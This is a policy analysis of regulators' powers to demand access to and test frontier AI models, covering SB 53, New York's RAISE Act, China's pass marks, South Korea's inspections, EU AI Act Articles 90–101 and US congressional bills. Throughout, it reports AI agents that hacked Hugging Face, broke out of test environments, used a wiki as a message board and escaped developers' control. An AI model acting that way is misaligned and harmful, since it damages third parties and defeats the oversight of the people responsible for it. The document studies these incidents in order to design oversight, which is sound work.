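That summer's hacks showed how narrow the incident rule is. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The gap comes largely from the law's definitions. A loss of control counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and "catastrophic" harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.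 A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also trigger the rule, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which originally opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended act as aligned with California's law, with the same framework and the same kind of report for each model.

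New York is stricter in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. Developers need the state's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Large developers must also pay a share of the supervisor's costs and file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement is a registration of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not require the developer to pass a test.

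The supervisor will be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and it can write rules, which its Californian counterpart mostly cannot. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows rules to implement the Act "as needed" and mentions extra reporting and publication requirements. The office might try to use this power to require a particular evaluation. Such a rule would probably exceed that power, because the Act contains no duty to run prescribed tests for the rule to implement.

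Neither law expressly empowers officials to order a test or demand access to a model. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has had to use older powers to find out more about the summer's incidents. His office subpoenaed OpenAI and sued the company on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports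 that the suit accuses the company of obstructing the investigation.

These are allegations in a pending case, but the complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the state learned something important from its questions, but not the details an engineer would need to judge how serious the incidents were. Nothing in SB 53 lets the state have anyone rerun the tests.

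### China sets pass marks

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Before releasing a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. Officials can refuse to accept a filing, so it works much like a licence. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were also putting their own questions to companies' models during the review.

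A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, says what the assessment should contain. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as formally a recommendation, but a company that wants to complete its filing has good reason to meet it. The provider builds three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each and has to reach these results:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result required |
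|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed content risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Model refuses no more than 5% |

The last row is meant to stop a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything remotely sensitive. The questions in that bank cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions, which a cautious developer would be most likely to make its chatbot avoid. The standard also requires human reviewers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

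A provider knows exactly what it must do, and an official can check the arithmetic. But the results may reveal little about dangerous capabilities, because the 31 risks concern content: political speech that the state forbids, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. The pass marks are also too loose for rare but serious dangers. A model that answers 5% of the questions it should refuse still passes. If each rephrasing of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who made 14 attempts would more likely than not get at least one. That may be tolerable for an embarrassing remark about a politician, but not for instructions to make a pathogen.

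The inspection duty in the 2023 Measures is broader than anything in the American state laws. When the authorities inspect a service, the provider must cooperate, explain its training data (sources, scale and types), its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and supply the "necessary" technical and data support. The text does not mention a right to order a particular test, but the requirement to supply support seems broad enough to cover one, and a company whose launch depends on the regulator is unlikely to dispute this. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can order corrections and suspend the service. Officials must keep what they learn confidential.

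The Measures do not apply to research and development that is not released to the public. They therefore do not cover a Chinese developer's internal tests of a hacking agent, even though the Hugging Face attack started from an internal test of this kind.

### South Korea's inspections

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Like California's law, the Act does not specify the tests they must use.

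If the ministry suspects a violation or receives a complaint, it can demand materials and send officials into a company's offices to examine its records. It can also order the company to stop or correct the violation. A correction order might require the company to carry out an assessment it had skipped, which would come close to ordering a test. But the Act does not expressly let officials test a model themselves, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The publicity of an inspection probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

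### Who should choose the test

Suppose an official learns from a developer's report that its cyber tests kept every agent offline, although the company plans to sell agents with internet access. Under California's law, the official can ask whether the company followed its own framework. A European official can ask whether the testing was state of the art and, under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, can demand documents, run an evaluation or request corrective measures. The most direct response would be to order the developer to repeat the test with a simulated internet connection and hand over the logs by a given date, but none of the self-testing duties in Europe or the American states gives officials that power.

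A legislature could try to close the gap in advance by writing the methods into law. This would make results comparable, which they often are not now, as the example of the refusals shows. Prescribed methods would also be easier to enforce, because a court could check whether a company had asked its model 2,000 questions, but would need expert witnesses from both sides to settle a dispute over "state of the art". Companies could also no longer choose the tests on which their models happen to look safe. California's legislature found that developers' reporting was not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the statute it passed standardises only the headings of the report and leaves the measurements to each company.

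The usual reply is that fixed methods go out of date. China's question banks suit a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, but they would reveal very little about agents that work together, like those that attacked Hugging Face. Developers can also train against a known test. If the questions are public or stay the same for long enough, a model can learn the right responses and score well without becoming any safer. This can happen without cheating, because test questions that circulate online can end up in the training data by accident.

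Martino Lena accepts this objection and says it is overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards. Lena proposes instead that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where a developer has to make a value judgement, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Each company would have to state and justify its choice at each point, and officials could then see which companies were consistent outliers. This would make the reports much easier to compare, but a company that explained a poor choice well could still go ahead with it.

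The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The objection is strong against fixed questions and pass marks, but weaker against rules about how testing is done, because developers can't train a model to do well on them. Such rules could give testers at least 20 days, give them access to a version without safeguards, or ban the developer from reading the evaluators' questions. The Code already includes similar terms, but several are softened by words like "adequate" and "appropriate". Making those terms firmer would have the fewest drawbacks.

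A power to order a specific test has an advantage over a list of tests set by statute, because an official can choose the test after seeing the model and the company's report, and can keep the questions secret until the day of the test. But this power requires officials who know enough to choose a good test. An office without that expertise would probably order the same test again, and developers would soon learn to prepare for it.

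## How the European Commission can demand access to a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and test it, and Article 101 backs this power with fines. If an EU official distrusts a developer's cyber tests, the Commission can run its own, but it cannot order the developer to repeat them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid system shared between the Commission and the member states. The Commission is responsible for general-purpose models, and its AI Office does the work.

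The Act left the details to a second law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did. Both laws speak of "requests" for access, but a provider can be heavily fined for refusing one.

### From an alert to an evaluation

The process can start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* reproduces, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission has no duty to act on the alert, but if it does, it must first inform the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative.

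Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to wait for an alert. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during investigations.

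Under Article 92 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself only on one of two grounds. It may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, "in particular" after an alert about a concrete risk. The words "in particular" mean that the Office can also act on other evidence, such as a news report or a complaint. This second ground requires no earlier request for information.

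The Commission will probably follow the order Christoph describes, requesting documents before it evaluates a model. But it can legally evaluate the most capable models, which are the most likely to need an urgent test, without requesting documents first.

On either ground, the AI Office must consult the Board first. The Board gives an opinion but has no veto, and Article 92 sets no deadline for the opinion.

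The Office may then choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This can save both sides work, for instance if the provider has already run the missing test but left it out of its report. A reluctant provider could also use the dialogue to delay.

### What an access request contains

An access request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the period for providing access, and the fines for not providing it. The European Commission's implementing regulation also requires the Commission's decision to specify the conditions for access and the means, tools and components it wants, which can range from an API to the model weights.

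The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a provider can object to handing over its weights if the testers only need to send the model prompts, while the Commission can insist on deeper access if it wants to know what a model could do without its safety filters.

The decision may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without them, a provider could grant API access and still make a serious test impractical. For example, a test that runs an agent 3,000 times, with 200 calls to the model per run, needs 600,000 calls. This takes ten hours at 1,000 calls a minute, but nearly six weeks at ten calls a minute. The regulation separately forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation.

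The provider must give access without undue delay and within the time limit set in the decision. The regulation itself does not fix a number of days. The provider can ask for more time if it does so before the limit expires and gives reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay would harm its investigation.

### Measures and fines

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request three kinds of measure from a provider. It can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

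The Commission's power under Article 93 to request compliance measures does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to test for and reduce systemic risks. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can demand better safeguards. The text does not attach the same condition to a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". This is odd, since a recall is the harsher measure. In practice, a court would probably expect good evidence for a recall as well, and an evaluation is the obvious way to get it.

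The AI Office may hold another structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. This is faster, but a vague commitment would close the matter without reducing the risk much.

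*Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access to a model, so a provider can't lower its maximum fine by refusing a test that would have exposed a breach. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing access, but Article 101 contains no lower tier.

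The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion can therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The fixed sum sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so small providers face a larger maximum fine relative to their size, at least on paper. The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate, and it must take account of commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice.

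For a large company, a fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which usually means a charge that increases with each day of non-compliance, but it does not set a rate or clearly authorise them. So a provider that refused access for a year might owe no more than one that refused for a month, although the Commission may treat a longer refusal as more serious.

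The implementing regulation allows the Commission to open formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. It can request information or access before opening them, and in urgent cases it can even order interim measures. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a decision. It can reopen them later, for example if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the Commission relied on false information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

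### An imagined case

Suppose that Corvane, an invented developer with a turnover of €20 billion, sells a coding agent across the EU. The agent has internet access, but Corvane's report to the AI Office describes cyber tests in which every agent was offline.

On 1 March 2027 the scientific panel sends the Office an alert, because a university team has seen the agent attack computers it had not been told to access. Article 90 gives Corvane no right to reply at this stage. The Commission has no deadline for responding to an alert and can decide to do nothing.

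On 15 March the Commission requests the logs of Corvane's cyber tests and gives it four weeks to respond. Corvane can object that some of the logs are irrelevant to its compliance, and can ask for more time. It gets an extra week and sends heavily redacted logs on 19 April. The redactions are risky because the Commission can fine Corvane for an incomplete answer. The Commission could now stall by sending further requests without ever deciding that the answers are insufficient.

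Instead, the AI Office consults the Board about an evaluation. Waiting for a regular meeting could take months. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March. But Article 92 does not require a meeting, so suppose the members reply in writing by 10 May. Corvane has no formal part in the consultation, though it can lobby national governments.

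In the three weeks of structured dialogue that follow, Corvane objects that an official test is unnecessary and offers to run an online test itself and share the results in the autumn. The Commission welcomes the offer but does not wait. An understaffed office would probably be most tempted to stall at this point, because waiting takes no effort and the offer sounds cooperative.

On 7 June the Commission adopts a decision requiring Corvane to give access within two weeks to a version of the model without safety filters, at 1,000 calls a minute. Corvane can now argue that removing the filters goes beyond the purpose of the test, that two weeks is too short, or that one of the independent experts the Commission appointed to run the test recently worked for a competitor. It can also ask the EU courts to annul the decision, but doing so does not automatically suspend the decision. The Commission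 allows one more week, and Corvane gives access on 28 June, 17 weeks after the alert.

The testers finish on 23 August and report that the agent left its practice network through a simulated internet connection in 9 of 300 runs. No deadline requires the Commission to act on this result, so it could stall again. Corvane disputes how realistic the test was, but in a second dialogue it offers to monitor the agent more closely and restrict its internet access. In October the Commission makes these commitments binding and closes the case without a fine.

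Suppose Corvane had refused access when the original two weeks ran out on 21 June. The Commission opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings on 19 July, and Corvane has until at least 9 August to reply. The Commission can then fine Corvane up to €600 million, and Corvane can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. But even the maximum fine wouldn't give the Commission access to the model, so it still wouldn't know whether the agent is dangerous. Restricting the model's sale is a stronger threat, although the Commission would have to justify it without the evidence it was seeking.

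Very little of the delay in the first version was legally required. The Commission could have used the systemic-risk ground, skipped the information request and the dialogue, and given the Board a week to comment and Corvane another week to provide access. It would have had access to the model by mid-March. Neither law sets a minimum period for any step before the preliminary findings.

The Commission is also under little pressure to hurry. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information or access, or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. These periods resemble those in competition law, but AI models change much faster than the markets that competition officials usually investigate. By October, Corvane might well have replaced the agent that the panel warned about.

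### The first four months

The European Commission had said in advance, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, that "technical compliance dialogues" would be a first tool of choice and that the AI Office could use its formal powers where these dialogues were not enough. On 31 July, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's hacks, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

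The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55. The title probably comes from competition law, where a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but can be fined if it ignores a later, binding one. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar process under the AI Act, with a second request sent before a provider is fined for not replying. Article 101 makes no such distinction, so the second request looks more like a courtesy than a legal requirement.

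Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about evaluators concerns some of the vaguest terms in the Code of Practice, such as "adequate" access.

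It is less clear which companies received the requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gives the same figure only for companies that received questions about copyright, so the number asked about safety may be much lower. Virkkunen named no companies, but confirmed that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen likewise cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies outside the informal talks.

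Christoph had suggested sending formal requests to every signatory of the Code to set a baseline. The Commission chose not to send them to companies that were already talking to it, which rewards cooperation and saves staff time. But Article 101 penalises misleading answers to formal requests, and probably not misleading answers in informal conversations. The companies with the most capable models may therefore have had the weakest legal duty to answer accurately.

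The Commission's tone changed in September. On the 7th, it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Four days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and raised the possibility of a recall. "The AI Act is fully enforced", he said. His warning had no legal effect. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, although the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

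On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin two days later. According to Bot Mutiny's account of her remarks, the questions concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. These were much the same subjects as in August.

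The Commission sent a second round of requests in November. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) reports in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* that Regnier confirmed on 25 November that each company had received two requests and answered both. He declined to disclose the number of incidents.

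On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies may argue that the Act exempts research and testing, an issue that *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised in October.

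The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 by 6 December 2026, and the spokesperson's statement almost rules out one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The Commission could have asked another provider for access without announcing it, since Article 92 does not require it to. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but it got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation, and nobody has reported a formal demand for either model.

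Some campaigners think this is too slow. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups that urges EU leaders to use all their powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their case is reasonable, given that the hacks became public in July. But many of the Commission's questions are about past events. Logs and interviews are better for answering these, since a test of a model cannot establish how many times its developer lost control of it. An outside test could, however, check the developers' answers to the question about models becoming harder to monitor.

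Lack of staff may also explain the caution. Fortune reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The precedent Christoph cites from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that the pace is fairly normal. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

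If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will be taking a step towards a possible fine, but it may never ask for access to a model. It could also demand access without opening proceedings. The reports of a formal investigation therefore do not mean that European officials are about to test either company's models.

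## Bills in the US Congress to make government testing compulsory

By 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed any law requiring developers to open their frontier models to outside testers. Members had proposed several ways to do so, and the three most ambitious had appeared, or reappeared in stronger form, in the previous few weeks. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would turn the Trump administration's informal approvals into a formal requirement.

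None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors must reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats take control of Congress that month. This should help the stricter proposals, although President Trump can still veto them.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Control over release | Status on 5 December 2026 |
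|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block a model | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government must approve a model first | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model | Published, with no Republican sponsor |
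| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | A new AI Safety Board | Board gets access 45 days before release | Cruz blocked passage on 29 September |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Third-party auditors | Injunctions against developers that break the rules | June discussion draft, followed by FRONTIER |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department | No deployment until the model meets safety criteria | In committee since September 2025 |
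| Cantwell's framework | Government and third parties | Undecided | Principles without bill text |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Disputed | Government could block a model, subject to court challenge | Stalled in September without a published text |

### SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act

All three recent bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government stop dangerous ones. They differ on who does the testing and how much the government must decide in advance.

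The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including a developer's own internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

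SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, make a company set and keep to limits on how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers go much further than testing, and the bill may lose the votes of members who would support testing alone.

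Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, the victim could presumably seek damages without waiting for a regulator to act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties for violations and "due process" for developers. It does not explain how a company would appeal against a blocked release. This omission is important because a developer can lose its lead over a competitor if a release is delayed by a few weeks.

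Maloy's reasons are more modest than the bill. She said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and she welcomed an outside check on their work. Jacobs pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so its details may change.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the copy of his press release at Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The testers would be independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government approves to check whether developers meet safety requirements. Schiff had already argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026),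 that Congress had failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He wanted "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, and a law requiring every company to have them, including those that had not volunteered.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations. It gives the government power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. This gives developers more freedom in how they make a model safe and avoids fixed standards going out of date. It may also make the blocking power harder to use, because officials cannot point to a breach of a written standard. They have to persuade a court that a particular model is too dangerous, and the developer can reply that it was never told what the limit was.

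### Warner's request and Cruz's objection

On 29 September, the day Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee. Unanimous consent is faster than the usual process, but any senator can block it by objecting. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The result does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Warner said he would keep pushing it.

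The bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Warner introduced an earlier version in July as S. 5061. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), that version would have required developers to give the National Security Agency model weights and details of how the model runs at least 21 days before release.

Europe's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A period of 21 calendar days includes only 15 working days, while 45 calendar days include about 32. The 45 days in the September bill would therefore let testers finish a 20-day evaluation and still have more than two weeks to repeat tests that gave worrying results or discuss a fix with the developer.

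Cruz objected to the board's authority. He has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). He might mean private assessors or courts. Either would reduce the influence of a government board, and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models gives a senator reason to want someone outside the administration to decide. But private assessors would need a legal right of access as much as a government board does, and a court reviewing a decision to block a model would still need someone's test results as evidence.

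Cruz seems open to some federal control over releases. At the time, he was negotiating a bill with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would have let the government block certain unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court.

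The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test models, while Cruz described his aim as dealing with catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered this the bill most likely to produce action that year. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was "frustrated" and that a committee could take up a bill only after the November election. In December, Hashim and colleagues did not count any bill from these talks among the three serious ones.

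House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House event on 29 September, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### From audits to testing

Most of these ideas predate the summer's hacks. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. The department would have to start an evaluation programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until it met the bill's safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The programme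 would red-team systems and examine their training data and weights.

The programme is partly meant to inform permanent regulation. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight based on the results. Under the bill's text, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, the programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill a year later.

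The next major attempt, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, relied on audits. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published it in June 2026. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, reports that the draft came out of months of negotiation and that Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large developers' main duties would have been to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to third-party audits. The auditors would have checked companies' safety practices, which is less direct than having officials test each model before release. The bill would also have given CAISI a basis in law.

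Obernolte and Trahan followed this in July with the original FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that version, describes it as "a visibility bill at heart", although it also gave the government an emergency power. Trahan's later revision gives evaluations a more developed role, but Obernolte is not a sponsor. Trahan has said she and Obernolte are still talking.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has made the same shift. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards. Her six-point framework of 7 October instead calls for standards written by NIST and "continuous" testing by the government and third parties, with independent audits to check compliance. It also covers open-source models. Cantwell has not decided on the penalties, but a committee aide told Roll Call they could be civil or criminal. The framework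 has no legal text, but it may still matter because she was in line to return as the committee's chair if Democrats won the Senate.

### Which developers the bills cover, and what refusal costs

The Obernolte and Trahan proposals use different criteria to decide which developers have duties. The June draft reserved its main duties for companies with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the July bill, anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be a "frontier developer" and would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). To count as "large", a developer would also need $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over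 36 months. It would then have to publish a safety framework, register and undergo an independent audit every year.

A start-up that had spent $3 billion on AI in three years but earned only $200 million a year would escape the June draft's duties for large developers. The July bill would require it to undergo an annual audit if it had trained a frontier model. The July definition is better for catching dangerous research, because a company can build a powerful model long before it has many customers. It still has gaps, since a company that spent $900 million would avoid the audit even if its model were just as capable.

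The proposed fines vary by at least a factor of ten. The June draft set a maximum of $1 million a day, while the Hawley and Blumenthal bill sets that amount as a minimum. Warner's July bill starts at $100,000 for each day that a model remains available without the required access. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day, $1 million is less than 2% of daily revenue and $100,000 is about 0.2%. A company competing closely with others might accept either fine in order to launch early. Fines can exceed the minimum, but for the biggest developers the power to stop a release is probably the stronger threat.

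### The argument over state laws

Congress can preempt state laws by replacing them with a federal law or preventing states from enforcing them. Supporters of preemption want developers to follow one national set of rules. Cruz has said a federal standard must deal with a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the national rules. Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing these laws and ordinary preemption.

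Safety groups criticized the draft's preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to three functions. By December, none of the three main bills preempted stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

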